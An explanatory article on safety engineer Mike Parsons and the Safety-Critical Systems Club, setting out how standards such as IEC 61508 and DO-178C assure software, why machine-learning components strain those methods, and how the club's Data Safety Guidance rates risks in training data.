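# Mike Parsons on machine learning and the limits of traditional safety assurance

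## Mike Parsons and how safety-critical systems are traditionally assured

Mike Parsons is a British safety engineer who directs the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a professional network for people who work on safety-critical systems. These systems, such as railway signalling, aircraft controls and hospital prescribing software, can kill or injure people if they fail. His field is assurance, which means both the work of giving justified confidence that such a system is safe enough and the evidence this work produces. Parsons doubts that the profession's methods suit the complex, connected and partly autonomous systems that engineers now build. Those methods were developed before such systems used machine learning (ML), in which developers fit a component's behaviour to data, and they rely on somebody having written the behaviour down.

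### Career, club and writings

Parsons began his career in 1988 working on medical imaging systems. He later worked for the IT companies Logica and CGI and for NATS, the main British provider of air traffic control, on projects that ranged from satellite navigation to civil aviation messaging. In *60 Seconds with … Dr Mike Parsons*, an interview for the club's newsletter, Parsons (2022) said he was proudest of a Logica project, the tracking and monitoring system for the Ariane space rocket, which he then installed at the launch site in French Guiana. He also recalled that Logica staff asked of risky projects whether a tabloid could write a snappy headline blaming the company if they went wrong.

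By the time of the interview, Parsons was a research fellow at the University of York, in the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, which worked on the safety of robots and autonomous systems, including those that use ML. The programme's director, McDermid, thought safety engineering was at a crossroads and, in *Safe, Ethical & Sustainable* (2022), wanted safety engineers to weigh harms and benefits to society and the environment as well as injuries to individuals. Parsons's biography on the SCSC's *Data Safety Initiative* page, as of June 2026, mentions healthcare projects, including hospital patient records and electronic prescribing.

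The club began in 1991 as a forum on the dangers of computers, which were then moving into every industry. The British government and a research council paid for its first three years. Tom Anderson and Joan Atkinson, who ran the club until 2016, recall in the same newsletter that 256 people came to the first meeting, in Manchester, and that the organisers had to move it from a small room to the main auditorium. Parsons became events coordinator in 2014 and managing director in 2019. He runs the annual symposium and chairs two working groups, one on data safety and one on the assurance of services. The club's groups publish guidance, which engineers may adopt or ignore because the club cannot approve or forbid a product, and they hope to influence the bodies that write formal standards.

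Parsons's name appears on several kinds of text, some of which are better evidence of his views than others. He has written prefaces to the symposium proceedings, papers with co-authors, and newsletter pieces such as a report on a seminar about whether anyone can quantify risk. Many people contributed to the working groups' guidance, which includes the Data Safety Guidance on managing the risks that data brings. Paul Hampton, the newsletter's editor since 2019, writes its editorials. In his editorial for the club's thirtieth anniversary, Hampton says that DO-178 and IEC 61508, two standards every safety engineer now knows, did not exist when the club first met. IEC 61508 did come out later, in 1998, but the first DO-178 appeared in 1982.

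### One rule, from hazard to requirement

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for the functional safety of electrical, electronic and programmable systems. Aviation authorities use the guidance in DO-178C, the current version of DO-178, to approve software in civil aircraft. According to Lundteigen's *Functional Safety* (2026), many engineers in the 1980s objected to putting safety functions into software at all. They could see how a hardwired relay worked, but a software fault might lie hidden for years until some rare condition triggered it. Both standards won acceptance for software by requiring a chain of evidence. The rule that a train must stop if the signal ahead is red is simple enough to show how this chain works.

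Safety work begins before anyone writes code. Goodloe, in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, describes two kinds of analysis, one that looks for hazards and one that looks for the ways parts can fail, with their causes and effects. Engineers commonly apply a list of guide words to each intended action. Pepperl+Fuchs, which makes industrial sensors, gives its customers a list that includes "no", "less", "early" and "late". If the action is "apply the train's brakes", "no" means that the brakes are not applied and the train runs past the signal. "Less" means that it brakes too weakly, "early" means that it brakes too soon and delays the passengers by a few minutes, and "late" means that it starts braking after the last point from which it could stop in time. The engineers enter the results in a hazard log, which is the first piece of evidence.

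The log has to cover hazards outside the software. In October 2021 two passenger trains collided near Salisbury after one of them failed to stop at a red light. The club's newsletter reported the investigators' preliminary finding that the cause was almost certainly poor grip between wheels and rails. A program that commanded the brakes at every red signal could still have failed to stop the train on those rails.

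Engineers then write safety requirements for each hazard. "Stop if red" is too loose to test, so an engineer might write, "When the train is moving and the signal reads red, or the reading is invalid, the software shall command the emergency brake within half a second." (The half second is made up for the example.) Goodloe calls a requirement this exact an actionable specification and defines correctness to match. Let ψ be a condition on the starting state and φ the requirement. A system S is correct if, whenever ψ holds and S runs, S finishes in a state where φ holds. Here ψ is a moving train with a red or unreadable signal, and φ is a brake command within the time limit. Any run that starts with ψ true and ends with φ false is a failure. This step produces the written requirement and a link back to the hazard it addresses.

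### How much rigour the rule deserves

Safety engineering, Parsons said in his interview, is "all about managing risk, not eliminating it altogether", and a project has to decide how much effort each function merits. IEC 61508 expresses the decision as a safety integrity level (SIL), a grade from 1 to 4 of how dependable a safety function must be. For a function that acts rarely, such as an emergency shutdown that a plant needs less than once a year, the grade limits the chance of failure on each demand. A train meets signals all day long. For functions in frequent or continuous use the standard counts dangerous failures per hour instead:

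| SIL | Dangerous failures per hour | In other words |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ | fewer than one in 100 million hours |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | fewer than one in 10 million hours |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | fewer than one in 1 million hours |
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | fewer than one in 100,000 hours |

Suppose a railway runs 1,000 trains for 5,000 hours a year each, or five million operating hours a year in total. If the railway tolerates at most one dangerous failure of the stopping function across the fleet in twenty years, the failure rate must stay below one in 100 million hours, which puts the function in SIL 4. At the highest failure rate SIL 2 allows, the same fleet would have five such failures a year.

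No one can demonstrate the SIL 4 figure by running the software, since 100 million hours is more than 11,000 years. Software faults are also present from the first day, unlike wear in a relay, and cause failures whenever the right conditions arise. Lundteigen points out that reliability calculations cannot always account for such systematic faults. IEC 61508 therefore also sets requirements for the development process, the tools and the competence of the people, and these are stricter at higher SILs.

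DO-178C relies on this second approach alone and sets no failure rate for software. Software is assigned a level from A to E based on the worst effect a fault in it could have on the aircraft, as determined by a separate safety assessment. The level determines how many objectives the developer must meet and how many of those must be met "with independence", meaning that someone other than the author must check the work.

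| Level | Worst effect of a fault | Objectives | With independence | Main additions to the level below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | None on safety | 0 | 0 | None |
| D | Minor, such as a changed flight plan | 26 | 2 | Accurate, traceable high-level requirements; tests of the program against them; control of versions |
| C | Major: much smaller safety margin or heavier crew workload | 62 | 5 | Detailed requirements, design and source code, with checks on each; tests that run every statement |
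| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries among passengers | 69 | 18 | Tests that take every decision both ways; many more independent checks |
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 | The strictest coverage measure; still more independent checks |

The biggest step is from level D to level C, which adds 36 objectives and extends the checking from the finished program to its design and source code. In *Explicate ’78*, a study for the American aviation regulator, Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed the reasoning behind every level. They found that the developer makes the same basic claims at levels B and A, and that all the extra objectives of level A serve to raise confidence in those claims.

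### Tracing, reviewing and testing the rule

Once the rule has a grade, the developers give the requirement a number and carry that number through the detailed requirements, design, code and tests. This produces a table of links, which is the evidence from this step. Developers can trace the links forward to check that every requirement has code, and backward to check that all the code has a requirement. The backward check would catch a line that releases the brake after thirty seconds if no requirement called for it.

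Reviewers then read the requirement, the design and the code, and record what they questioned. A good reviewer of the train rule would ask whether half a second is soon enough at the train's top speed, and what the program counts as an "invalid" reading. For the most critical software, someone other than the author does much of this review.

Testers derive tests from the requirements, not the code, because a test derived from the code tends to repeat any misunderstanding the programmer had. They feed in a red signal and time the brake command on the computer that the train will carry. They also feed in a green signal, no signal and a nonsense value. According to Goodloe, testing has to show that the system meets its requirements, that it does nothing unintended, and that it tolerates the faults named in the safety analysis. The test procedures and results go into the file.

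Structural coverage measures how thoroughly the tests exercised the code. The train rule comes down to one decision: brake if the train is moving and the signal is either red or unreadable. A single test with a moving train and a red signal runs the braking statement, which satisfies level C. Level B requires the decision to come out both ways, so the tester adds a stationary train at a red signal. Neither test would reveal that the check for unreadable signals was broken. Level A closes this gap with modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), under which the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. Four tests are enough:

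| Test | Moving | Red | Unreadable | Brake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | yes | no | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | no | yes | no | no |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the colour of the signal, tests 2 and 3 only in whether the program can read it, and tests 1 and 4 only in whether the train is moving. The answer changes in each pair. If the coverage report shows code that no test reached, either the tests are incomplete or the code does something nobody asked for.

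### The safety case

The file now holds a hazard log, requirements, trace tables, review records, test results and a coverage report. Somebody still has to explain why these documents show that the train is safe. That explanation is the safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, traces the safety case to British industry. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens argued that whoever creates a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulators should set goals instead of prescribing methods. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, the official inquiry recommended safety cases for the offshore industry. Reportable accidents there fell by more than 75 per cent within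 a decade, though a disaster on that scale would have changed behaviour under any rules. The insistence on an explicit argument came from nuclear engineers. In the late 1970s Britain was considering an American reactor design in which computers handled the emergency shutdown, and the engineers had no good way to fit computers into the narrative reports they usually wrote.

A safety case has a claim at the top, evidence at the bottom and steps of argument in between. For the train, the top claim might be that the stopping function is acceptably safe on a named line with named rolling stock. Narrower claims would sit below it: the analysis found the credible hazards, the requirement deals with them, the code meets the requirement, and the brakes can stop the train as required on that line's rails. The hazard log supports the first of these, and the trace tables, reviews and tests support the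 third. Software tests cannot establish the fourth, which needs evidence about how the brakes perform, including when there are autumn leaves on the rails.

Such an argument never amounts to proof. Rushby warns of confirmation bias, the tendency of people who want a system approved to look for reasons to approve it. He recommends that reviewers look for "defeaters", specific reasons why a step in the argument might fail, such as wet leaves. He is most concerned that a one-off safety case, which perhaps only its developers and a regulator will read, gets less independent scrutiny than a standard that a whole industry has debated.

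Standards have the opposite weakness, because they demand evidence but leave the argument unstated. In *Explicate '78*, a paper for the club's own symposium, Holloway (2015) observed that DO-178C does not directly explain how its objectives contribute to safety. When Holloway and Graydon filled in the missing argument, they found that it drew a conclusion about safety from premises about correctness alone. The inference holds as long as the separate safety assessment has identified every requirement needed for safety. If the assessment has missed one, the developer can meet every objective and still deliver a dangerous system. Rushby reported in 2015 that some serious aircraft incidents had been traced to faulty requirements, but none to faulty software.

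All these steps also assume that the system is deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same result. Safety arguments have traditionally relied on proof of this, and on proof that the behaviour is safe across everything the system does, according to *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology. Such proof is fairly easy for the train rule, because its three yes-or-no conditions make eight cases, and a tester can run them all in a morning. There is no such list of cases for a component that has learned from photographs to tell a red light from a green one.

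## Why Parsons thinks established safety methods fall short for AI

Parsons first criticised the established methods out of concern about complexity in general, and AI became central to his criticism over about two years. In his 2022 newsletter interview, he said the profession's techniques for analysing complex systems were "not up to the job". He described systems as increasingly dynamic and distributed, with vast hidden complexities, and mentioned autonomy only in brackets. He wanted a new set of tools for reasoning about such systems.

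He also pointed out that safety engineers have historically learned from accidents, and he feared terrible accidents, perhaps involving self-driving vehicles, that nobody could explain. When investigators trace a train collision to poor grip on the rails, engineers can enter that cause in the next train's hazard log and design against it. If investigators can find only that a network of millions of fitted numbers gave the wrong answer, engineers have little to record or design against.

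### The prefaces of 2023 and 2024

In *The Future of Safe Systems* (2023), his preface to that year's symposium proceedings, Parsons wrote that safety practices had to adapt to AI and ML, especially where machines recognise objects and make decisions by themselves. He argued that most people can no longer understand the complexity of the systems that keep them safe, so they "cannot sensibly be relied upon to take over" when one suddenly fails. He concluded that a system must be fail-safe, with several levels of resilience, and must be able to explain its decisions.

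The premise about people has good support. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, with a safety driver on board. McDermid blamed the accident partly on the job of supervising the car, which was critical but dull, and partly on the use of untrained, casual drivers. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *How Safety Culture has to Change with AI* (2025), Catherine Menon's report on a seminar that Parsons hosted, records similar points from two speakers. Michael Wright said that people perform badly in monitoring roles, and Paul Traub said that operators end up further "out of the loop" as automation increases. A car at 70 miles an hour travels more than 150 metres in the five seconds that a distracted driver might need to look up and understand the road.

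Explanations are harder to defend as a safety measure. Goodloe thought in 2022 that a recorder like an aircraft's black box would help investigators after an accident but would do little for assurance beforehand. Explanations meant for users were still too technical, and people often trust the wrong things. Explanations can also be false. When the newsletter's editor asked the club's steering group, including Parsons, what would trouble safety engineers in 2052, one unattributed answer was systems that make up explanations for their decisions.

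Parsons put his case most bluntly in the next year's preface, *Safe AI Systems* (2024). Systems were becoming more complex and connected, he wrote, and engineers had no established tools for analysing them, because they were "too opaque, have too many parts, interfaces and interactions" for the old techniques. Of these complaints, only opacity is particularly about ML, since an air traffic network with no ML can also have too many interfaces. Parsons did not say that assuring a system containing AI would always be impossible. He expected AI to help with safety work, perhaps by writing safety cases, and reported that the club had set up two working groups, on safe AI and on complex systems, to produce new guidance.

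Alexander, a senior lecturer at York, shares the worry about opacity and says that no one understands generative AI as fully as engineers understood earlier computer systems. His view is not independent confirmation, since both men are two of the seven people who wrote York's *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026). McDermid, another of the seven, notes in *AI Safety and Security* (2025) that safety engineering has responded to many changes in technology since the 1950s.

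In the interview and the abstracts of the two prefaces, Parsons criticises established practice in general and does not name IEC 61508 or DO-178C. The criticism of standards comes from the club's working groups. His own data safety group says current standards do not sufficiently address data. The autonomous systems group, which Philippa Ryan led in 2022, says the same of autonomy and adds that accepted methods may not be practical for analysing it.

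*Looking Beyond the Horizon* (2025), by Daniels and Parsons, considers how software can cause harm even if nobody thought it had anything to do with safety. The Post Office had used figures from Horizon, a faulty accounting system, to prosecute hundreds of people who ran its branches. The traditional process has a gap here, because it begins only once somebody has decided that a system could hurt people. The paper is not about ML, and its abstract does not name the two standards either.

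The Safety-Critical Systems Club lists another paper by Parsons, *AI and Safety Critical Systems*, from December 2025, for its next symposium. In the event's unsigned programme, the club (2026) said that engineers still had to establish ways to analyse AI for safety.

### Specifying a pedestrian

The abstracts give Parsons's conclusions but not most of his reasoning, which has to be filled in from general engineering principles. These support some of his conclusions better than others. A component that finds pedestrians in a car's camera images is a good case for testing them.

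To make "detect every pedestrian within 50 metres" as exact as the rule that a train must stop at a red signal, somebody would have to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. The definition would have to cover a child partly hidden by a parked van, a man carrying a mattress, a woman in a wheelchair and somebody lying in the road, at night, in rain and against a low sun. Goodloe similarly asks what would count as the specification of a hummingbird, even for a developer with gigabytes of photographs. Engineers use ML for such tasks because nobody knows how to write the specification, so the examples have to stand in for it. A tester can get people to label more pictures and count the component's mistakes, but the resulting percentage describes only those pictures, and applying it to others requires a statistical argument.

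Engineers can make the problem smaller by restricting the operational domain, which is the set of conditions, such as place, weather and traffic, in which they intend the system to work. A shuttle that crosses a campus at walking pace in daylight will meet less variety than a city taxi, but it may still meet the man with the mattress. In conference slides from 2025, exida, a functional safety company, lists what developers then have to confirm: that they used enough training data, that the data covers the whole operating domain, and that the scenarios of use match it. The number of combinations to cover grows quickly. Ten factors such as light, rain and clothing, with five values each, make almost ten million combinations, and that count leaves out any factors nobody thought of.

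Parsons, Rivett and Anderson (2023) warn in *What the first 100 years of the railways can teach us* that machine learning in road vehicles could interact unpredictably with unforeseen scenarios and with human-driven cars.

The argument from missing specifications is strong for perception but weak where ML replaces a function that engineers already understand. Goodloe's counterexample is ACAS Xu, which warns pilots of a collision and tells them how to manoeuvre. Engineers already know how to build collision avoidance conventionally, so they can specify what an ML version must do and test it against that specification.

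### Repeatable but hard to predict

A network that stays fixed after training is usually deterministic, although engineers often call ML non-deterministic. It does the same arithmetic on the same input and gets the same answer. The exception is that some processors add numbers in a varying order, which can alter the last digits and, very occasionally, the answer. In *Introducing Autonomous Systems into Operations*, McDermid and Parsons (2023) carefully qualify the term, writing of "non-deterministic (or at least not easily explainable) behaviours".

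Many generative models choose each word by a weighted random draw, so the same question can get different answers, although developers can usually turn this randomness off. Retraining is a bigger problem. When a programmer corrects a conventional program, reviewers can see which lines changed and retest whatever depends on them, but retraining can change every number in a network at once. The new version may recognise wheelchairs but miss some cyclists that the old one found, so the old test results are weak evidence about the new version.

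A small change to the input can also change the answer of a fixed network. Higham (2026) describes a scan of some writing in which researchers altered the pixels so slightly that people see no difference. A state-of-the-art AI system read it as "a robot may now injure a human being", where Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics has "not" instead of "now". Higham writes that all AI classifiers seem to be susceptible. Because the researchers chose the alteration to fool the system, the example shows that the weakness exists but not how often a car would encounter it through accidental changes such as dirt on a lens.

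Goodloe gives the formula for the property engineers would like to have. A network N is locally robust at a picture x₀, within a distance δ, if

∀x: ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ ⇒ N(x) = N(x₀)

The formula means that every picture that differs from x₀ by no more than δ gets the same label as x₀. This is exact enough for software tools to check, although in 2022 they could do so only for small networks. A network can satisfy the formula and still be wrong, for example if it labels the man with the mattress a van in the original picture and in every near copy. Each check also covers only one picture and its near copies. The train rule had eight cases, but a colour image just 32 pixels square, with 256 levels for each of its three colours, can take 256³⁰⁷² forms, a number with 7,399 digits.

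### Requirements without lines of code

In an ML component, requirements can be traced only as far as a file of fitted numbers. The program that runs the network mostly repeats multiplications and additions, and the same program could run a network that looks for tumours, so a reviewer can find no line of code that deals with children or bicycles.

Tracing backward from code to requirement does not work either. A pedestrian detector may have come to rely on the pavement in its training pictures, and so miss people walking on a road without one. This behaviour is unwanted, as it was when a stray line of code released the train's brake, but the detector has no such line to find.

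Structural coverage loses most of its value as well. Goodloe observes that testers can easily activate every neuron in a network and learn very little from it. Even the strict coverage measure for level A aircraft software would not help much. An untrained network with random weights runs the same code as a trained one, so tests that satisfied the measure for one would probably satisfy it for the other. Parsons's word "opaque" is fair here. Developers can still link a requirement to a set of pictures and a test score, but much of the safety case then depends on the data, including any faults in it.

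### Ninety-nine per cent and one in 100 million

In October 2021 Parsons chaired the seminar on quantifying risk. According to his report, McDermid noted that measures of ML performance, such as in recognising objects on the road, are typically "9X%, not 10⁻ˣ as we might hope". Developers report that a component is right 95 or 99 per cent of the time, while a safety engineer wants a failure rate such as 10⁻⁸ an hour, the upper limit for SIL 4.

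A hypothetical classifier that makes ten decisions a second, or 36,000 an hour, and is wrong 1 per cent of the time makes 360 errors an hour. If every error were a dangerous failure, that would be 36 billion times the SIL 4 limit, and to meet the limit the classifier could make only one error in 3.6 trillion decisions.

But most errors are not dangerous. The classifier may take a cyclist for a pedestrian when the car would stop for either, or mislabel a tree that is nowhere near the road. The errors are also not independent, because images taken a tenth of a second apart are almost the same picture. A network that misses the man with the mattress once will probably miss him in the next nine images too. If the errors were independent, the car could solve the problem by treating the road as clear only after ten images in a row without a pedestrian, since the chance of missing somebody in all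 ten would be 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. The true rate of dangerous failures lies somewhere between 360 an hour and practically none, and it cannot be calculated from the accuracy score.

The score also depends on which pictures the testers used. At the same seminar, Peter Ladkin of the firm Causalis distinguished risk, where you know the die is fair, from uncertainty, where you don't. A score of 99 per cent describes a risk only if scenes occur on the road in the same proportions as in the test pictures.

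Engineers could instead try to measure the rate of dangerous failures directly. If these failures happen at a constant rate of λ an hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below λ, testers need that chance to be no more than 5 per cent, so the system must run without a dangerous failure for at least ln(20)/λ hours, or about 3/λ. The last column below is based on the imaginary railway's five million operating hours a year.

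| Rate to rule out, per hour | Hours without a dangerous failure | One system running non-stop | 1,000 trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ (SIL 1) | 300,000 | 34 years | 3 weeks |
| 10⁻⁶ (SIL 2) | 3 million | 340 years | 7 months |
| 10⁻⁷ (SIL 3) | 30 million | 3,400 years | 6 years |
| 10⁻⁸ (SIL 4) | 300 million | 34,000 years | 60 years |

Using a fleet seems workable for the lower grades, but its trains would carry passengers before the railway knew whether they were safe. A single dangerous failure or a change to the software would undermine the calculation.

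Nothing in the formula is specific to ML. Ladkin (2025), in the mailing-list exchange *FOSDEM talk by Paul Sherwood*, recalls that Littlewood and Strigini showed in 1993 that statistical evaluation cannot establish the requirements of SIL 2 to SIL 4. It can only confirm in hindsight that a system met them. Standards therefore rely on process evidence, and it would be unfair to blame ML for failing a test that ordinary software cannot pass either. But process evidence is weaker for ML. Engineers have an exact requirement, readable code and a test of every case for the train rule, but none of these for the pedestrian detector, so there they depend more heavily on statistics that cannot establish the rates they need.

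McDermid gave the seminar other reasons to distrust predicted accident rates. The models usually assume that the system and its surroundings will not change, and they leave out very rare, very severe events. A very safe system may also never produce enough failures to correct the prediction. He still thought the predictions were useful, and he proposed grading assessments on a five-level scale, from "unrepeatable" to an unattainable "ideal".

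### Running the systems, and what they might be worth

If engineers cannot establish whether a system is safe before it enters service, they have to keep monitoring it afterwards. McDermid and Parsons address this problem in their 2023 paper on safety management systems, the procedures, training and culture an organisation uses to keep its operations safe. They imagine a site, such as a campus or a factory, that receives an autonomous machine, and work out what the site's managers would have to change.

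Some of McDermid and Parsons's proposals deal with the limits of specification. Managers would set areas where the machine must not go and hours when it must not run, and would tighten these limits when a fault appeared. Other proposals deal with changes to the data that can alter a machine's behaviour, which include ML training data, maps and settings. These changes often arrive through an over-the-air update, so a site may need a testing ground, a way to reverse a bad update and regular briefings for staff. McDermid and Parsons also expect that several machines may create a danger together even when each works to specification.

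They do not treat a human with a remote control as a dependable backup. An operator might steer a vehicle towards an obstacle by mistake, and the vehicle might override the command to avoid a crash. The radio link can also drop out. If it stayed down for a set time, the machine would have to abandon its task or manoeuvre to keep the risk as low as possible. This is roughly what Parsons's demand for fail-safe systems would mean in practice.

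After an accident, McDermid and Parsons want the site to preserve the exact state of the machine's software, settings and data, which may require a black box. This partly addresses Parsons's fear of accidents that nobody can explain, since investigators could replay what happened, though they might still not learn why the network produced the output it did. The paper is a proposal and reports no results from a site that had tried it. McDermid and Parsons also assume that the manufacturer supplies a safety case for the machine, which is very hard to write when specifications are missing and traceability is broken.

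Parsons does not argue against using autonomy. *Could the Introduction of Assured Autonomy Change Accident Outcomes?* (Twomey, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022), which he co-wrote, reviews accident reports from air traffic control, aviation, roads and shipping. It identifies areas where an autonomous function could have changed the outcome by replacing or helping the person involved. The method favours autonomy, because accident reports leave out the occasions when a person prevented an accident, and they cannot include the new accidents that autonomy might cause.

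In their railway paper, Parsons and colleagues accept that self-driving vehicles will have some accidents but still expect major benefits, including fewer road deaths. They cite the steam age as a precedent. A locomotive killed William Huskisson at the opening of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway in 1830, and confusion over signalling led to 23 deaths in the Clayton Tunnel in 1861. Better designs, safer working methods and new laws followed. But those reforms were possible because people could find out what had gone wrong, and in his interview Parsons had doubted whether they could do so with AI.

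At the June 2025 seminar, participants asked whether AI was mature enough for safety-critical systems. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) still describes the technology as relatively immature overall. Ben Fulford of the engineering firm BMT spoke about the risks of not using AI. In the closing discussion, Parsons raised several topics the seminar had not covered, including what a near miss might look like in AI. On a railway, a near miss can be obvious, as when a train stops just short of another. But if a car's detector misses a pedestrian in nine images and finds her in the tenth, the car may brake in time without anyone inside noticing anything unusual. The only trace would be in the recorded data, and McDermid and Parsons warn that searching it for early signs of danger will take significant effort.

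## Training data as something to be assured for safety

If an ML component's behaviour comes from its training data, engineers need a way to assure that data. Parsons chairs the Data Safety Initiative, a working group that has spent more than a decade on a method for assuring data of any kind, which it publishes as the Data Safety Guidance. The group began with data such as nautical charts, patient records and railway signal layouts, and turned to ML later.

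### Why data gets its own analysis

The initiative grew out of a 2012 seminar called "How to Stop Data Causing Harm", and the group first met in January 2013. Its members agreed that data had contributed to several incidents and that safety practices and standards did not sufficiently address it. The SCSC still publishes that statement, along with the group's aim to provide clear guidance on managing data as distinct from software and hardware.

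In version 3.7 of the guidance, the Safety-Critical Systems Club (2025) describes 38 incidents, from the Battle of Agincourt to the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. In the San Bernardino derailment of 1989, nobody had entered the actual weights, so the system worked from estimates that were too low. The algorithm was not at fault, and testing it would not have revealed the problem. At Lake Peigneur in Louisiana in 1980, an oil rig drilled into a salt mine and the lake drained into the hole. Investigators could not tell whether the rig was in the wrong place or the mine's maps were inaccurate. The group chose its cases arbitrarily and took the accident reports at face value, so readers cannot estimate from these cases how often data is to blame.

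The complaint about standards is too broad for some industries. Aviation has had a standard for processing aeronautical data since 1998, and the group itself cites it. ISO's *Medical devices*, which applies an existing risk management standard to devices that use ML, covers data management and unwanted bias. The group presents its guidance as a supplement to existing standards, which take precedence where they already set objectives for data.

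The distinction between data and software is not sharp. Engineers may disagree about whether a file of instructions for 3D printing an aircraft part is data or a program. The group treats data separately for practical reasons. People can change it easily, reuse it where it does not fit, lose track of who owns it, and keep using it after it is out of date. The fitted numbers in an ML component are even harder to classify, because they are data that functions as a program.

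Parsons returned to the theme in *The Data Elephant* (2015) and in later essays on kinds of data risk, written with Paul Hampton. In 2020 he gave a talk at York on "dark data", the statistician David Hand's term for data that matters but is missing. The group's guidance now covers dark data and its opposite, "dazzle data", surplus data that hides what matters.

The group finished its first draft of the *Data Safety Guidance* in 2014 and has issued a new version almost every year. Version 3.2 (Safety-Critical Systems Club, 2020) added an appendix on ML. By version 3.6 (Safety-Critical Systems Club, 2024), the guidance included large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, as part of a "potentially hazardous use of data". Version 4.0 (Safety-Critical Systems Club, 2026) divides the material into three volumes: requirements, advice on meeting them, and background. The group describes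 the process as substantially unchanged, so the steps and tables below follow version 3.7.

### From a list of data to a list of risks

The method has four stages, which a team repeats whenever the system or its data changes.

First, the team establishes the context by describing the system, identifying its stakeholders and answering eight questions about the organisation's exposure to data risk. The answers give a rating from 0 to 4, and a project rated 0 can stop there. The team also lists the system's "data artefacts", the important pieces of data it uses or produces. To help with this, there is a checklist of 25 categories, one of which is data used to train an ML system.

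Second, the team identifies risks. It reviews past accidents, works down from each function to the data the function needs, and works up from each piece of data to what would happen if it were faulty. The upward analysis uses guide words, as in the study of the train's brakes, but here the team asks what happens if the data loses a property that safety depends on. Version 3.7 has 23 such properties, each with its own guide words. The last column below applies seven of them to a pedestrian detector:

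| Property | Meaning | Guide word | Possible fault in the training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | The data is correct and unaltered | Incorrect | Somebody labelled a pedestrian as a lamp post |
| Completeness | Nothing is missing | Insufficient | No image shows a wheelchair |
| Fidelity | The data matches the real world | Partial loss | Some weather is far too rare |
| Timeliness | The data is up to date | Loss | The images predate electric scooters |
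| Traceability | The data can be linked to its source | Partial loss | Nobody knows where one batch came from |
| Goldilocks | There is neither too much nor too little | Too much | Thousands of images show the same street |
| Explainability | Somebody can explain the data to those who need to know | Loss of skills | The one engineer who chose the images has left |

Version 4.0 adds a twenty-fourth property, clarity, for data that exists but people cannot find. Guide words are only prompts, though, and a team using them can still miss problems. In a 2020 study that used the group's list, the facilitator realised that the team had overlooked what would happen if data overloaded the system, or if the system kept rejecting bad data for a long time.

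### Setting the level

In the third stage the team gives each risk a Data Safety Assurance Level (DSAL), from 0 to 4, which expresses how rigorously the data must be assured. The level depends on how severe the harm could be and how likely it is:

| Severity | Harm to people | High likelihood | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight injury to one or two people | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | Slight injuries to several, or one serious injury | 2 | 1 | 0 |
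| Significant | Slight injuries to many, or a few serious injuries | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Major | A number of serious injuries, or one death | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths | 4 | 4 | 3 |

To judge likelihood, the team rates five things as high, medium or low: how directly a fault in the data would lead to an accident, how far the system relies on the data, and how hard it would be to prevent, detect and correct the fault. The lowest rating becomes the overall likelihood, because an accident that can happen only when every safeguard fails cannot be more probable than the least likely of those failures. The Safety-Critical Systems Club concedes that this may seem counterintuitive. The rule works only if the team counts only the safeguards it actually has, as the Club insists.

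In the fourth stage the team decides whether to avoid each risk, accept it, transfer it (for example, to an insurer) or treat it. The main table of treatments has 13 measures, and the level determines how strongly the group recommends each one:

| DSAL | Highly recommended | Recommended | No general recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| 3 | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 |

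The group highly recommends three measures at every level: documenting what the data is suitable for, writing traceable requirements for it, and recording whether it meets them. The biggest increase in recommendations is from level 2 to level 3, where the group also highly recommends measures such as recording how far each source can be trusted, restricting who can edit the data, and keeping backups of different kinds. After treating the risk, the team assesses it again.

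Eight more tables list specific techniques, but they cover only five of the 25 categories of data, and ML training data is not among the five. An ML team therefore has to adapt the most detailed part of the method before using it. The group encourages users to add their own categories.

The team records its decisions in a data safety management plan, which can be part of the project's ordinary safety plan. The data plan sets out who owns, produces and uses the data, how the DSALs affect development and testing, what checks the team will make, and who must approve the results. An appendix lists the treatments the team considers applicable and those it does not. Under version 4.0, the plan stays in force for the life of the system. A team that retrained its detector on new images would have to consider whether its earlier evidence still applied.

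### An illustration: rain at night

Suppose a company trains a car's pedestrian detector on 100,000 images, of which 500, or 0.5 per cent, show rain at night. (The example is invented and does not come from the guidance.) The car will spend 8 per cent of its hours in such conditions, so they are 16 times rarer in the training data than on the road.

The property at stake is fidelity, and the guide word is "partial loss", because the images represent most conditions well and one condition badly. The hazard is that on a wet night the detector misses somebody crossing the road and the car does not brake. One death makes the severity "major". Assume that the car has cameras but no other sensors, that nobody has checked the images for weather, and that there is no driver on board. The team might then rate the likelihood like this:

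| Characteristic | Assessment | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Directness | The gap could lead to an accident, but 500 images may turn out to be enough | Medium |
| Reliance | The detector relies on the images completely | High |
| Prevention | The team could add images but has not done so | Does not count |
| Detection | Nothing else would notice a missed pedestrian | High |
| Correction | The car has no way to work around the fault | High |

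The lowest rating that counts is medium, and a major severity with a medium likelihood gives DSAL 3.

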